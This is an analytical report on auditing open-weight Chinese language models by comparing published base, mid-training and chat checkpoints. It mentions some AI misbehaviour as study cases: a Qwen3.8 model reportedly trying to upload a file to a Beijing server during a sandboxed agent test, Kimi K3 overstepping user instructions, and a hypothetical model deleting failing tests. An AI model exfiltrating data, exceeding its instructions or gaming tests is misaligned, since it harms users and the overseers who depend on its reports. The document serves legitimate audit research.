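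In February 2026 Alibaba published Qwen3-Coder-Next-Base, a base model with the same total and active size as the general Qwen3-Next models. Qwen presents it as a foundation for coding agents, already strong at calling tools and recovering from errors, and does not name a parent model on its card. It is the right baseline for the finished Qwen3-Coder-Next but a doubtful one for the general Qwen3-Next models, because any difference between them and the base could come from the coding material in the base rather than from their post-training.

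### Why a recreated base model is not a baseline

At least one group tried to make the missing 32B base itself. According to the group's explanation, which a user quoted on Qwen's page for the 32B model, it trained the finished Qwen3-32B further on a multilingual pre-training dataset it had assembled, to restore a "pre-training style" model "as much as possible". It wanted to remove the language style left by Alibaba's supervised fine-tuning before doing its own post-training. Judging by the resulting model's name, that post-training involved distilling DeepSeek's R1-0528 into it.

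That is a reasonable way to prepare a model for a new purpose. It does not give an auditor the missing checkpoint, however, because more training does not undo earlier training. Write $W_{\text{base}}$ for the weights Alibaba kept, $\Delta_{\text{post}}$ for the change that its post-training made and $\Delta_{\text{new}}$ for the change that the group's extra training made. Then

$$W_{\text{chat}} = W_{\text{base}} + \Delta_{\text{post}}$$

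$$W_{\text{recreated}} = W_{\text{base}} + \Delta_{\text{post}} + \Delta_{\text{new}}$$

The auditor wants $\Delta_{\text{post}}$, but subtracting the recreated model from the chat model gives $-\Delta_{\text{new}}$, the negative of the change made by the group's own training. The recreated model would equal the original base only if $\Delta_{\text{new}}$ exactly cancelled $\Delta_{\text{post}}$, and there is no reason to expect that from training on a different dataset.

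Comparing outputs has the same problem. Suppose Qwen3-32B refuses many political requests about China and the recreated base refuses few. Alibaba's post-training may have introduced the refusals, or the original base may have had the tendency and the new dataset weakened it. If the recreated base refuses just as often, the tendency may come from pre-training, or it may have come from post-training and persisted through the extra training.

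The auditor could estimate the approximation's error by applying the group's procedure to Qwen3-14B, for which Alibaba published both the chat model and the base model. If the recreated 14B base behaved much like the real one, a recreated 32B base would be somewhat more credible. But Alibaba post-trained the two sizes differently, so a procedure that removes the effects of post-training from the 14B model may not remove them from the 32B.

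### What a small Qwen3 model can show about a large one

An auditor could instead study a smaller model that has a published base. Qwen3 offers six pairs of base and post-trained models, from 0.6B to 30B-A3B, and they take little compute to run. But Alibaba trained these smaller models largely by distillation from the two largest, the 235B and 32B. Only those two went through its full post-training (fine-tuning on long reasoning examples, reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, then further reinforcement learning based on preferences), and Alibaba has not published a base for either.

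When Qwen3 came out, Alibaba had not clearly documented the distillation. Interconnects wrote that it was probably mostly fine-tuning on large amounts of text generated by the bigger models. Comparing Qwen3-8B-Base with Qwen3-8B therefore shows what distillation did to an 8B model, not what reinforcement learning did to the teacher.

In the political refusals example, suppose that Qwen3-8B-Base treats requests about China and about foreign countries alike, while Qwen3-8B refuses far more of those about China. The auditor can correctly conclude that the 8B model acquired the difference, or began to show it, in post-training. Its 235B teacher may have acquired the difference during its own fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, or earlier, in pre-training. If the teacher acquired it in pre-training and passed it to the 8B model through the latter's post-training, the auditor's conclusion would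 be wrong for the 235B model.

Some of Qwen3's behaviours may also come from outside Alibaba. Interconnects observed that Qwen3's reasoning tends to start with "Okay,", as R1's does, and took this as a sign that Alibaba had used R1 to help train the models. A single common word is weak evidence, but if the suspicion is right, a behaviour in Qwen3-8B could have started with DeepSeek and reached the model through two rounds of distillation.

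Since the finished teachers are public, the auditor can narrow things down by giving them the same test:

| Qwen3-8B-Base | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-235B-A22B | What the auditor can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | Present | Present | The teachers may have passed it on. The stage at which they acquired it remains unknown. |
| Absent | Present | Absent | The teachers are an unlikely source. The choice of distillation examples, or the small model's imperfect imitation, is more likely. |
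| Present | Present | Present | Pre-training data that all sizes shared is a plausible source. |
| Absent | Absent | Present | Distillation did not carry it over, or the small model is not capable enough to show it. |

The last row matters most for agents. A model must be able to work on a program for hours before it can cheat in an elaborate way, and an 8B model may fail long before then, in which case its clean record would be a result of its limited ability. Interconnects also predicted that distilled models would do very well on benchmarks but be less robust across a wider range of tasks, so a small model might copy its teacher's refusals on familiar prompts but not on unusual ones.

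Small bases are more useful for questions about pre-training. Alibaba reported training Qwen3 on more than 30 trillion tokens of general data and another 5 trillion of higher quality. If Qwen3-14B-Base gives one-sided answers on a political subject, the unpublished 32B base quite possibly does too, because Alibaba presumably used much the same material for both. If the 14B base lacks a trait, that is weaker evidence that the larger bases lack it, because Interconnects estimated that the smallest models did not train on the full amount of data, and larger models also remember more of what they see.

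Testing several small Qwen3 pairs adds less evidence than the number of pairs suggests, because the models share teachers and probably many of the same examples. Six matching results are closer to one observation repeated than to six independent ones. Much the same applies to testing both sizes of DeepSeek's V4.

An auditor has even less information about Qwen3.5. Qwen's description of the whole series mentions large-scale reinforcement learning but doesn't specify which sizes received it. The same description appears on the card for Qwen3.5-9B-Base, which Qwen calls "pre-trained only" while listing post-training among its stages. So the auditor can't assume that the 9B pair (base and post-trained) went through the same process as the 397B flagship, or that it was distilled from the flagship. The 9B base still had 430,144 downloads in a month.

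### Qwen3.8: the published file and the hosted service

Alibaba had long kept its largest models, named Max, for paying customers of its cloud service. TechNode's *Alibaba launches next-gen Qwen3.8 with 2.4 trillion parameters* (2026) reported the unveiling of Qwen3.8 on 3 August. On 12 August, Alibaba published Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, its first open Max-class model. At one byte per parameter, its weights would take up 2.4 terabytes, so an auditor would need three of the eight-chip H200 servers described in the previous section just to load them.

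Qwen describes Qwen3.8-Max, its hosted model, as the official version "based on" the published one, with more features. The published model reads only text, always reasons before it answers, and handles 262,144 tokens unless the user extends that limit. The hosted model also accepts images, can answer without reasoning, handles a million tokens by default, and comes with built-in tools.

Some of these differences could come from settings or from software around the model. But image input requires extra components that turn an image into something the model can process, and developers normally train the model to use them. The file must therefore lack at least some of the weights behind the service. Alibaba has not said explicitly whether the text part of the model is identical in the file and the service.

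The model card for the published model, Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, has a table of benchmark results with a column for Qwen3.8-Max but none for the published model itself. Max scored 43.6 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, and Hugging Face lists the same score for the published model. The two may well perform identically on text questions, but an auditor should test the published model before relying on that score.

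An audit of the downloaded weights suits a company that runs them on its own servers, but a customer of Alibaba's cloud needs evidence about the service. An auditor can compare the downloaded model with the service by sending both the same text prompts, with reasoning switched on and the same effort level and sampling settings. If the service refuses a question that the downloaded model answers, the cause could be different weights, hidden instructions or a filter on Alibaba's servers. If their answers agree, that supports applying the findings about the downloaded model to the service's text answers in reasoning mode. Agreement doesn't show how the service responds to images or behaves with reasoning switched off, because the downloaded model can't process images or run without reasoning.

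An incident with another Qwen3.8 model shows why a company might want more than the finished weights. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next previews the Qwen4 architecture. SemiAnalysis gives it 125 billion parameters in the main model plus a 51-billion-parameter table of n-gram embeddings, and Qwen's card describes the weights as post-trained. In October 2026 the Canadian AI company Cohere reported that the model had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a sandboxed test (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*). A model can attempt this when it works as an agent with tools and a network connection. Interconnects' 2025 argument that open-weight models are just lists of numbers that "will never be able to send data to China" therefore holds only for the weights on their own.

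Cohere competes with Alibaba, which is a reason to want other people to repeat the test, and with open weights they can. Finding out where the behaviour came from is harder. The model might have seen the server's address in code during pre-training, or practised uploading files there as a routine step during agent training, or someone might have trained it to do this on purpose. With a base model, an auditor could give both checkpoints the record $c$ of the test up to the moment of the upload, and compare how likely each model is to write the server's address $a$ next:

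$$\log p_{\text{chat}}(a \mid c) - \log p_{\text{base}}(a \mid c)$$

A result near zero, with both probabilities high, would point to pre-training or to something in the test record. A large positive result would point to post-training, though the auditor could not tell whether the cause was an accident of agent training or a deliberate addition. Without the base model, the auditor can measure only the post-trained model's probability.

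Alibaba went back to keeping its flagship closed with Qwen4-Max on 16 November 2026. It said it had removed training data meant to improve the model's skill at cyberattacks, kept data for defensive work, and added safety training against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Removing the attack data should leave even the base model without some of that skill, whereas safety training may only teach a model to refuse while the knowledge remains. An outsider could use a base model to distinguish missing knowledge from trained refusal, but Qwen4-Max is available only as a hosted service.

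Alibaba has more open Qwen4 models to come. TMTPost's *阿里正式发布Qwen4*, a Chinese news brief from the day of the Max launch, reported that the company would release the small and medium sizes one after another. Faisal mentions only the full weights and a compressed eight-bit copy for the first of these, Qwen4-35B-A3B. If Alibaba returns to its practice with Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, the remaining smaller sizes are the most likely to have base models.

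## Moonshot and Zhipu: flagship base models in mid-2025 and what followed

In July 2025, Moonshot and Zhipu each published a base model alongside the finished version of their flagship, but neither appears to have done so for a flagship since. Whether Alibaba published a base model, by contrast, depended partly on the model's size.

Moonshot AI is a Beijing start-up that makes the Kimi models. Zhipu, which came out of Tsinghua University, makes the GLM models and has called itself Z.ai in English since 2025. In the table, "No" means the developer's own list or report of the release includes only finished models. The other labels mean the same as in the Qwen table.

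| Release | Date | Base model published? |
|---|---|---|
| **Moonshot** | | |
| Kimi K2-Instruct | July 2025 | Yes, K2-Base |
| K2-Instruct-0905 | September 2025 | No new base |
| K2 Thinking | November 2025 | No new base |
| K2.5 | January 2026 | No |
| K2.6 and K2.7 Code | 2026 | Unconfirmed |
| K3 | July 2026 | Apparently not |
| K3.1 Pro | October 2026, weights in November | Apparently not |
| **Zhipu (Z.ai)** | | |
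| GLM-4-0414 | April 2025 | Yes, at 32B |
| GLM-4.5 and GLM-4.5-Air | July 2025 | Yes, both |
| GLM-4.6 and GLM-4.7 | Late 2025 | Unconfirmed |
| GLM-5 | February 2026 | No |
| GLM-5.1 and GLM-5.2 | By July 2026 | Unconfirmed |
| GLM-5.3 | August 2026 | Apparently not |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 2026 | Apparently not |

Moonshot has been more open with its small research models. It released base models for both Moonlight, a 16-billion-parameter model published with code for its training algorithm, and Kimi Linear, a 48-billion-parameter model from October 2025 that tested the attention design Moonshot later used in K3. Neither is an ancestor of a flagship, so an auditor can use them to learn about Moonshot's methods but not to find out where K3 got a particular behavior.

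### Kimi K2: one base model, three finished ones

K2 has 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for each token. Moonshot pre-trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens, according to the company's technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025). Moonshot then post-trained the model on a large collection of synthetic agent records and put it through a joint reinforcement learning stage in real and simulated environments.

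Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page for the Kimi K2 family, *Kimi-K2* (2025), lists K2-Base alongside K2-Instruct, the September update and K2 Thinking. In late 2025 it showed about 4,700 downloads for K2-Base and 220,000 for K2 Thinking.

An auditor can compare K2-Base with K2-Instruct to attribute a behaviour to post-training, but not to separate the effects of the agent records from those of the reinforcement learning. K2-Base is a less certain baseline for the two later models, because Moonshot may have done more next-token training before either of them without publishing the resulting checkpoint, and an outsider would have no direct way to tell.

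### K2-Base is an outdated baseline for K2.5

The uncertainty becomes a serious problem with K2.5, which can process images as well as text. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), Moonshot's technical report, announces the release of only the "post-trained" checkpoint. The nearest public base model is K2-Base, which has a similar name and the same number of parameters, but Moonshot did a great deal of training between the two.

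Moonshot first trained the vision encoder, which handles image input, on about 1 trillion tokens. This did not change K2, because Moonshot paired the encoder with the small Moonlight model. It then trained the encoder and K2 together on 15 trillion tokens of text and images, giving more weight to code than before. Finally, it trained them on 500 billion tokens in sequences of about 32,000 tokens and on another 200 billion in sequences of up to about 262,000. This last material included long examples of worked reasoning, and post-training started after it.

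The language model therefore went through about 15.7 trillion further tokens, slightly more than in the whole of K2's pre-training. (The report's text rounds the total to 15 trillion.) K2-Base sits about halfway through K2.5's next-token training:

$$\frac{15.5}{15.5 + 15 + 0.5 + 0.2} \approx 0.50$$

The interval is far wider than in the other comparisons that an auditor might make:

| Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint | Next-token training in between | Post-training in between |
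|---|---|---|---|
| K2-Base | K2-Instruct | None reported | All of it |
| DeepSeek V3-Base | DeepSeek V3.1-Base | 0.84 trillion tokens | None |
| K2-Base | K2.5 | About 15.7 trillion tokens, with images | All of it |

Suppose K2-Base treats political requests about China and about foreign countries alike, while K2.5 refuses far more of those about China. If the later model were K2-Instruct, that result would point to post-training. With K2.5, the difference could also come from newer web text or from the reasoning examples that Moonshot added near the end. The auditor can say only that the difference appeared between the two checkpoints, a span that covers half of pre-training and everything after it.

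A positive result on K2-Base is more useful, because if K2-Base already refuses more requests about China, K2's pre-training was enough to produce the tendency. The auditor still can't be sure that K2.5 refuses for the same reason, since its later training could have taught the same tendency again.

K2-Base may not even be a direct ancestor of K2.5. The report says that joint training continued from a "near-end" checkpoint of K2, which suggests one from shortly before K2-Base was finished. Write $W_{\text{shared}}$ for the weights of that unpublished checkpoint and $\Delta_{\text{end}}$ for the change that the rest of K2's pre-training made. Then

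$$W_{\text{K2-Base}} = W_{\text{shared}} + \Delta_{\text{end}}$$

$$W_{\text{K2.5}} = W_{\text{shared}} + \Delta_{\text{joint}} + \Delta_{\text{long}} + \Delta_{\text{post}}$$

where the last three terms stand for the training on text and images, the training on long sequences, and post-training. An auditor who subtracts one set of language weights from the other gets

$$\Delta_{\text{joint}} + \Delta_{\text{long}} + \Delta_{\text{post}} - \Delta_{\text{end}}$$

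The last term is a change that K2.5 never went through. It may involve few tokens, but developers often save their best data for the end of pre-training. If K2-Base has a trait that K2.5 lacks, later training may have removed it, or K2.5 may never have had it.

### How images and older models complicate the comparison

Moonshot's own measurements suggest that even an auditor who cares only about text should take K2.5's image training into account. After a round of reinforcement learning on image tasks, the model's score rose from 84.7% to 86.4% on MMLU-Pro, a text test of general knowledge, and from 84.3% to 86.4% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, also in text.

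These gains are small, but an outsider would probably have credited them to training on text. Moonshot could identify their source because it had an unpublished checkpoint from before the image training. The timing of the image training also matters a little. In a separate experiment with fixed amounts of text and image data, models trained on images from the start scored 45.5 on text knowledge, against 43.1 for models trained on them only in the last fifth of training.

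The auditor has no baseline for behaviours that an image triggers. If K2.5 declines to describe a photograph of a protest, the auditor can't run the same test on K2-Base because it can't process photographs, and using a written description instead would be a different test.

Moonshot also used K2, K2 Thinking and several unpublished expert models to write candidate answers for K2.5's supervised fine-tuning. A behavior that K2 acquired in its own post-training could therefore have reached K2.5 through these answers. As with Qwen3's teachers, an auditor can run the same test on the published models, K2-Instruct and K2 Thinking, but not on the unpublished experts.

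The clean pair can be used to measure what post-training did to K2, but post-training may have affected K2.5 differently. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a relevant experiment by the company, an American maker of an AI coding tool. Cursor gave a smaller Alibaba model, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, three different amounts of extra next-token training, mostly on code. It then put each version through the same short fine-tuning and an identical run of reinforcement learning. The versions that had become better at predicting code also earned higher rewards in the reinforcement learning. The same post-training can thus have different results depending on the model's earlier training, and K2.5 was trained on twice as many tokens as K2.

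### Whether Cursor had private access to a K2.5 base

Moonshot must have had a K2.5 checkpoint from just before post-training. A commercial partner with access to it could compare it with the post-trained model, which outsiders cannot do, and publish the results without sharing the weights. Cursor is the most obvious candidate because it built Composer 2, the coding model it released in March 2026, on K2.5.

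Cursor may have had private access to a base checkpoint of K2.5. It calls K2.5 its "base model" and began with more next-token training, followed by a short round of fine-tuning and then large-scale reinforcement learning. This is the normal order for training an unfinished model, but it is slightly odd for a finished one because the new training may undo some of Moonshot's post-training.

Moonshot also said in a statement that Cursor used K2.5 through a platform run by Fireworks AI, an American hosting company, as part of an "authorized commercial partnership". The software developer Willison (2026) reproduced the statement on his blog.

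But Cursor's own wording suggests that it started from the public model. Rush's post on Cursor's website, *A technical report on Composer 2*, calls K2.5 an "open base model". When Cursor released Composer 2.5 in May, it said it had used "the same open-source checkpoint as Composer 2" (quoted in Digital Applied, 2026). Chowdhry (2026), in *Cursor*, also describes the starting point as open-source. The finished model is the only K2.5 checkpoint that fits this description. "Base model" here probably just means the model Cursor started from, which is how Hugging Face uses the label.

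Licence terms could also explain the partnership. K2's licence requires any product with more than $20 million in monthly revenue to display the name "Kimi K2" prominently. Digital Applied puts the annual revenue of Cursor's product at over $1 billion, or more than $80 million a month. If K2.5's licence had a similar condition, Cursor had a good reason to want a separate agreement, whichever checkpoint it used.

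So the evidence favours the public checkpoint but doesn't rule out private access. The same is true for Harvey, an American company that makes AI tools for lawyers. Xinhua's *中 오픈웨이트 모델, 글로벌 AI 핵심 기술로 부상* (2026), a Korean-language report by the Chinese state news agency, describes Harvey's Tenet as a further-trained version of K3 and doesn't mention an unpublished base.

If Cursor started from the finished K2.5, that model is the right baseline for Composer 2. A behaviour that both models show probably came from Moonshot, while one that appears only in Composer 2 came from Cursor's training or from the software around the model. To make this comparison, an auditor has to know which model Cursor started from, and Cursor did not name it at first. According to Digital Applied, Cursor described Composer 2 as "in-house", and a developer recognised Kimi's tokenizer (the component that splits text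 into tokens) within a day.

Cursor's report also gives an example of what only the trainer can see. During reinforcement learning, the model began to leave long chains of reasoning in code comments, and at times the terminal was the only one of its tools it used. Cursor watches for such habits during training and adds rewards to discourage them. If that worked here, the final model has neither habit, and an outsider with the first and last checkpoints could not tell that reinforcement learning had produced these habits.

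### GLM-4.5: a good pair with an uncertain starting point

Z.ai published a 32-billion-parameter base model in April 2025 as part of the GLM-4-0414 series. It later released base and finished versions of two larger models, GLM-4.5 with 355 billion parameters and GLM-4.5-Air with 106 billion, according to the *GLM-4.5* model card.

The release is convenient to audit. Both sizes come with a base model, as with DeepSeek's V4, so an auditor can check whether a result from one size holds for the other. Unlike V4, the base and finished models are available in the same 16-bit format, so subtracting one set of weights from the other does not add rounding error from a four-bit conversion. Two H200 chips are enough to run Air, the smaller model. Few people have downloaded the base models, however. In mid-2026, Z.ai's *GLM-4.5* collection on Hugging Face showed 671 downloads for the larger base and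 448 for the smaller, compared with 446,000 for the finished Air.

It is less clear what the base represents. According to Z.ai's account, quoted in *GLM-4.5* (Willison, 2025), the model was trained first on 15 trillion tokens of general text, then on 7 trillion of code and reasoning. After this pre-training, it went through "additional stages" aimed at particular uses. Z.ai then trained expert models and combined them into one, broadly as DeepSeek later did with V4.

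The additional stages probably amounted to about 1 trillion tokens, since Z.ai's model card for *GLM-5* gives a total of 23 trillion for GLM-4.5 and the two named stages account for 22 trillion. Z.ai's description fits a base model saved either after 22 trillion tokens or after all 23 trillion, and the GLM-4.5 model card does not specify which.

A trillion tokens is under 5% of the total, but these stages are mid-training, so they may have included instructions and worked reasoning. Suppose GLM-4.5 often restates a question before answering it, and GLM-4.5-Base does not. If Z.ai saved the base after mid-training, the behavior became visible in post-training. If it saved the base earlier, the model could have learned the behavior in mid-training, before any of the experts existed.

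An auditor can get some evidence of when Z.ai saved the base model by testing how it handles long text. GLM-4.5 can handle about 128,000 tokens, and developers usually train this ability late because long sequences take a lot of compute. The auditor could give the base a long document with an unusual name near the beginning and, at the end, a sentence that only that name completes, then repeat the test with increasingly long documents. If the base starts to fail at a length that the finished model handles easily, Z.ai probably saved it before the long-text training. If it handles the full length, it is probably a later checkpoint.

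GLM-4.5-Base may also be useful for auditing GLM-4.6 and GLM-4.7. When Z.ai introduced GLM-5, it compared the model's size and training data with those of GLM-4.5, not those of GLM-4.7, the immediate predecessor. This suggests but doesn't prove that GLM-4.6 and GLM-4.7 relied largely on GLM-4.5's pre-training. If so, GLM-4.5-Base is somewhat outdated for them, but much less so than K2-Base is for K2.5.

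### GLM-5 and K3: no public ancestor

GLM-5 has 744 billion parameters, more than twice as many as GLM-4.5, and uses a version of DeepSeek's sparse attention. Z.ai's *GLM-5* collection contains only the finished model and a compressed eight-bit copy of it. An auditor therefore has no baseline for GLM-5, not even an outdated one like K2.5's. GLM-4.5-Base can't be subtracted from GLM-5 because the two models have different shapes.

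GLM-4.5-Base is still weak evidence about GLM-5's training data. Z.ai increased the training data from 23 trillion tokens to 28.5 trillion. If it kept all the old data, that data would make up about four fifths of GLM-5's total. But Z.ai may have replaced much of it, so if a trait appears in both models, shared data is a plausible but unconfirmed explanation.

K3 is in the same position. Moonshot AI's announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), describes a 2.8-trillion-parameter model with a new architecture. Two days before the release, Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page, *Kimi-K3* (2026), showed one planned artifact, and the repository that followed is for a conversational model. Auditors also don't know how much training they are unable to examine, because NVIDIA's model page, *Kimi-K3*, lists the amounts of text and image data as undisclosed.

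The missing stages probably include several unpublished teacher models. *Kimi K3*, a set of third-party notes on Moonshot's technical report, describes supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning to train nine experts, then distillation of those experts into a single model.

Moonshot warns that K3 can be excessively proactive, a behaviour that would be worth tracing. When a user's wishes are unclear or a small problem comes up, the model may make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf. Moonshot attributes this to training that emphasised long, difficult tasks.

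The explanation is plausible, since a model that stops to ask questions may finish fewer long tasks, but outsiders have to take it largely on trust. With only K3, they can measure how often the model exceeds its instructions and test whether the clearer instructions Moonshot recommends help. If they also had a base model and an SFT checkpoint, they could give each one the same half-finished task and see at which stage of training the behavior starts.

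Moonshot also warns that K3 is meant to receive all of its own earlier reasoning, and that its output may become "highly unstable" if it takes over a session that another model began. This is a problem for tests in which each model continues from the same record, such as a record of the Qwen upload attempt. If K3 behaves strangely when continuing a record that K2.5 wrote, the unfamiliar record may be the cause. It is safer to have K3 do the task from the beginning.

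Cost is also an obstacle. The K3 download is 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), and Moonshot recommends running the model on 64 or more chips. Willison also notes that the licence is stricter than K2's. Large businesses that host models for others must now make a separate agreement with Moonshot, so the company may have a commercial motive for withholding the base model too.

### Later finished models as a partial substitute

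An auditor without a base model can still compare one finished model with the next. In late October 2026, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* introduced K3.1 Pro as "a post-trained version of Kimi K3" with much more post-training compute, including reinforcement learning across hundreds of areas. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported that the weights were on Hugging Face by 5 November.

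Auditors can use this to examine Moonshot's explanation for K3's excessive initiative. If more reinforcement learning on long tasks makes a model more likely to overstep, K3.1 Pro should do so more often than K3. An increase would support the explanation. A decrease would be only weak evidence against it, because Moonshot knew about the problem and may have trained against it.

K3 and K3.1 Pro may also differ in more than post-training. 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, an article on a Chinese technology news site, reports that Moonshot replaced some of K3's full-attention layers with sparse-attention layers. When DeepSeek made a similar change for V3.2-Exp, it also gave the model a lot more next-token training. If Moonshot also did this kind of training, it could explain a difference between K3 and K3.1 Pro that an auditor might otherwise attribute to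 post-training.

Z.ai's most recent models make a better case for this method. ChinaTechNews' *Z.ai Unveils GLM-5.3, a Revolutionary Open-Source Language Model* (2026) describes GLM-5.3 as a development of GLM-5.2 with extensive post-training, much of it on programming tasks in simulated developer workstations. The score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a security flaw into a working attack, rose from 24.4 to 54.4, according to Z.ai's figures in KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), an article on a German AI news site.

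An auditor can repeat that test on both models. If the result holds up, most of the improvement appeared between two finished checkpoints, probably through post-training alone. The auditor could then trace the improvement to a fairly narrow stage of training, even though the family has no public base model.

The method works less well for earlier releases. On CyberGym, which tests whether models can reproduce known flaws, Z.ai reported 23.5 for GLM-4.7, 43.2 for GLM-5, 77.2 for GLM-5.2 and 84.5 for GLM-5.3. The test settings may have changed between releases, so the differences may not be exact. GLM-5 also had both an entirely new pre-training run and new post-training. Testing a GLM-5 base model would have shown how much of the 20-point gain over GLM-4.7 was there before post-training.

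Even the latest comparison may lack a checkpoint. Z.ai offered GLM-5.3 to subscribers in mid-August but held back the weights for two weeks. KIberblick reports that the model had become better at finding security flaws than Z.ai had planned, and that the company wanted to make it safer first. If Z.ai did this by training the model further, the weights it published on 28 August differ from the ones subscribers had been using. An auditor who finds that the downloaded GLM-5.3 refuses to write an attack can't tell whether the subscribers' earlier version would have refused too.

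## StepFun, Xiaomi, ByteDance and InternLM: checkpoints between training stages

An auditor of GLM-4.5 can't be sure whether its base model comes from before or after mid-training. StepFun, a Shanghai start-up, avoided this ambiguity with Step-3.5-Flash by publishing one checkpoint from before mid-training and one from after. Xiaomi, ByteDance and the InternLM team at Shanghai AI Laboratory have also released more than the usual pair of base and chat models, mostly at sizes that a university group can run.

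| Release | Date | Base model | Other checkpoints besides the finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2, 7B and 20B | 2024 | Yes | Further pre-trained version, SFT checkpoint |
| MiMo-7B (Xiaomi) | April 2025 | Yes | SFT checkpoint, RL-only checkpoint |
| Seed-OSS-36B (ByteDance) | August 2025 | Yes | Second base, without synthetic instruction data |
| Step-3.5-Flash (StepFun) | February 2026, earlier checkpoints from about March | Yes | Mid-training checkpoint |
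| MiMo-V2-Flash (Xiaomi) | By March 2026 | Almost certainly | Unconfirmed |
| MiMo-V2.5 (Xiaomi) | After V2-Flash | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Step-3.7-Flash (StepFun) | After 3.5 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

The trees in this section show which checkpoint came from which. Each arrow is labeled with the training between two checkpoints, so an auditor can attribute differences between them to that training.

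### Step-3.5-Flash: checkpoints on both sides of mid-training

Step-3.5-Flash has 196 billion parameters, of which 11 billion are active for each token. StepFun's technical report, *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), gives an unusually full account of its next-token training:

| Stage | Tokens | Longest text, in tokens | Main data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, stage 1 | 14.6 trillion | 4,000 | Web pages, books, documents, code |
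| Pre-training, stage 2 | 3 trillion | 4,000, then 32,000 | More code, plus changes and discussions from software projects |
| Mid-training, stage 1 | 386 billion | 32,000 | Software engineering and tool use, with 81 billion tokens repeated from pre-training |
| Mid-training, stage 2 | 364 billion | 128,000 | Long synthetic reasoning tasks, long documents, examples for coding and search agents |

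(The pre-training stages add up to 17.6 trillion tokens, although the report's introduction puts the total at 17.2 trillion.)

```
Step-3.5-Flash-Base
└─ mid-training, 750B tokens ─> Step-3.5-Flash-Base-Midtrain
   ├─ SFT, then RL by domain ─> specialist models (unpublished)
   └─ SFT on the specialists' answers, then RL ─> Step-3.5-Flash
```

Mid-training made up only about 4% of the tokens but included most of the agent material. If Step-3.5-Flash sometimes deleted failing tests, as in the V4-Flash example, an auditor with only the base and chat models would probably blame post-training. But if the Midtrain checkpoint also deleted them and the base didn't, the behavior would have appeared before StepFun did any supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

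Mid-training may account for a good deal of the finished model's behaviour. On the discussion page for StepFun's *Step-3.5-Flash-Base-Midtrain*, a member of the team said the checkpoint had not been through SFT or RL, but one user took it for a newer version of the finished model. The user ran a compressed copy as a coding assistant, with errors in some programs but smooth results in two others. This is only one anecdote, but users would be unlikely to make the same mistake with a base model from 2023.

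Benchmark scores are a poor guide to what changed. Another user on StepFun's page compared the two checkpoints' results and found that Midtrain scored 14.1 points lower on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, but 3.0 points higher on HumanEval+. HumanEval+ has the same problems with more checks on each solution, so it should be harder to pass. Applying these changes to the base scores on StepFun's model card, *Step 3.5 Flash Base*, gives Midtrain 67.0 on HumanEval and 75.0 on HumanEval+.

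A change in programming skill alone can't produce that result. StepFun gave the base model three worked examples before each HumanEval problem and none for HumanEval+. If it tested Midtrain the same way, mid-training may have changed how the model responds to worked examples. That is unlikely to be the only cause, because the score on MBPP+, another programming test without worked examples, fell by 8.2 points. Someone replied to the user that the different data mix was responsible and that a little post-training restores many of these scores.

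StepFun reports that it froze the weights of the router, the component that chooses which parts of the network handle each token, throughout mid-training. If the published base is the checkpoint from which mid-training started, its router weights should therefore be identical to those in the mid-trained checkpoint. An auditor can check this without running either model. A mismatch would suggest that StepFun saved the base at some other point.

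After mid-training, StepFun fine-tuned a general model and used RL to turn it into specialists in mathematics, coding, tool use and other areas. It then returned to the mid-training checkpoint, fine-tuned it on the specialists' answers, and finished with more RL, so the chat model descends directly from Midtrain. DeepSeek combined its V4 specialists into one model in a similar way but did not identify that model's starting weights. The last arrow in the tree still covers fine-tuning, distillation and RL, and StepFun published no checkpoint from within that process.

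StepFun partly filled this gap by releasing its training code and a fine-tuning dataset called *Step-3.5-Flash-SFT*. The code for RL and evaluation was unfinished when StepFun wrote the base model's card. One user's copy of the dataset on Hugging Face has 1.62 million rows. An auditor who wants to know why the model refuses certain political questions can search the dataset for refusals, which would be more direct evidence than any comparison of checkpoints. Finding none would prove less, because StepFun describes the release as a balance between transparency and its commercial interests and may have left some examples out.

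The auditor could also fine-tune Midtrain on this dataset to approximate the missing SFT checkpoint. This is more promising than the recreated Qwen3-32B base, because training would start from the real parent. StepFun expects the result to be much closer to the finished model than Midtrain is, but not to match it. StepFun also doesn't state on the dataset's card whether the examples trained the first general model or the student that learned from the specialists. The licensing is awkward for companies, since users must comply with both Apache 2.0 and a non-commercial licence. StepFun's release pages offer no pre-training or mid-training text.

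### InternLM2: the parent with the less obvious name

In early 2024, before "mid-training" was a common term, the InternLM2 team published its models from before and after such a stage, as InternLM2-Base and InternLM2. According to *InternLM2 Technical Report* (Cai, Cao and colleagues, 2024), the team pre-trained the models on 2.0 to 2.6 trillion tokens. The mid-training stage, called "enhancement training", covered the last 24 billion or so, about 1% of the total. Its data was a concentrated mixture for reasoning, mathematics and knowledge, and nearly two thirds of it was scientific and technical text.

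InternLM also published its chat model at two stages of training. InternLM2-Chat-SFT is the model after fine-tuning on 10 million examples. InternLM2-Chat is the same model after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare answers, a reward model is trained to predict their preferences, and the chat model is trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

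It would be natural to assume that the four form a single chain from InternLM2-Base through InternLM2 to the two chat models. They don't:

```
InternLM2-Base
├─ enhancement training, 24B tokens ─> InternLM2
└─ SFT ─> InternLM2-Chat-SFT
   └─ RLHF ─> InternLM2-Chat
```

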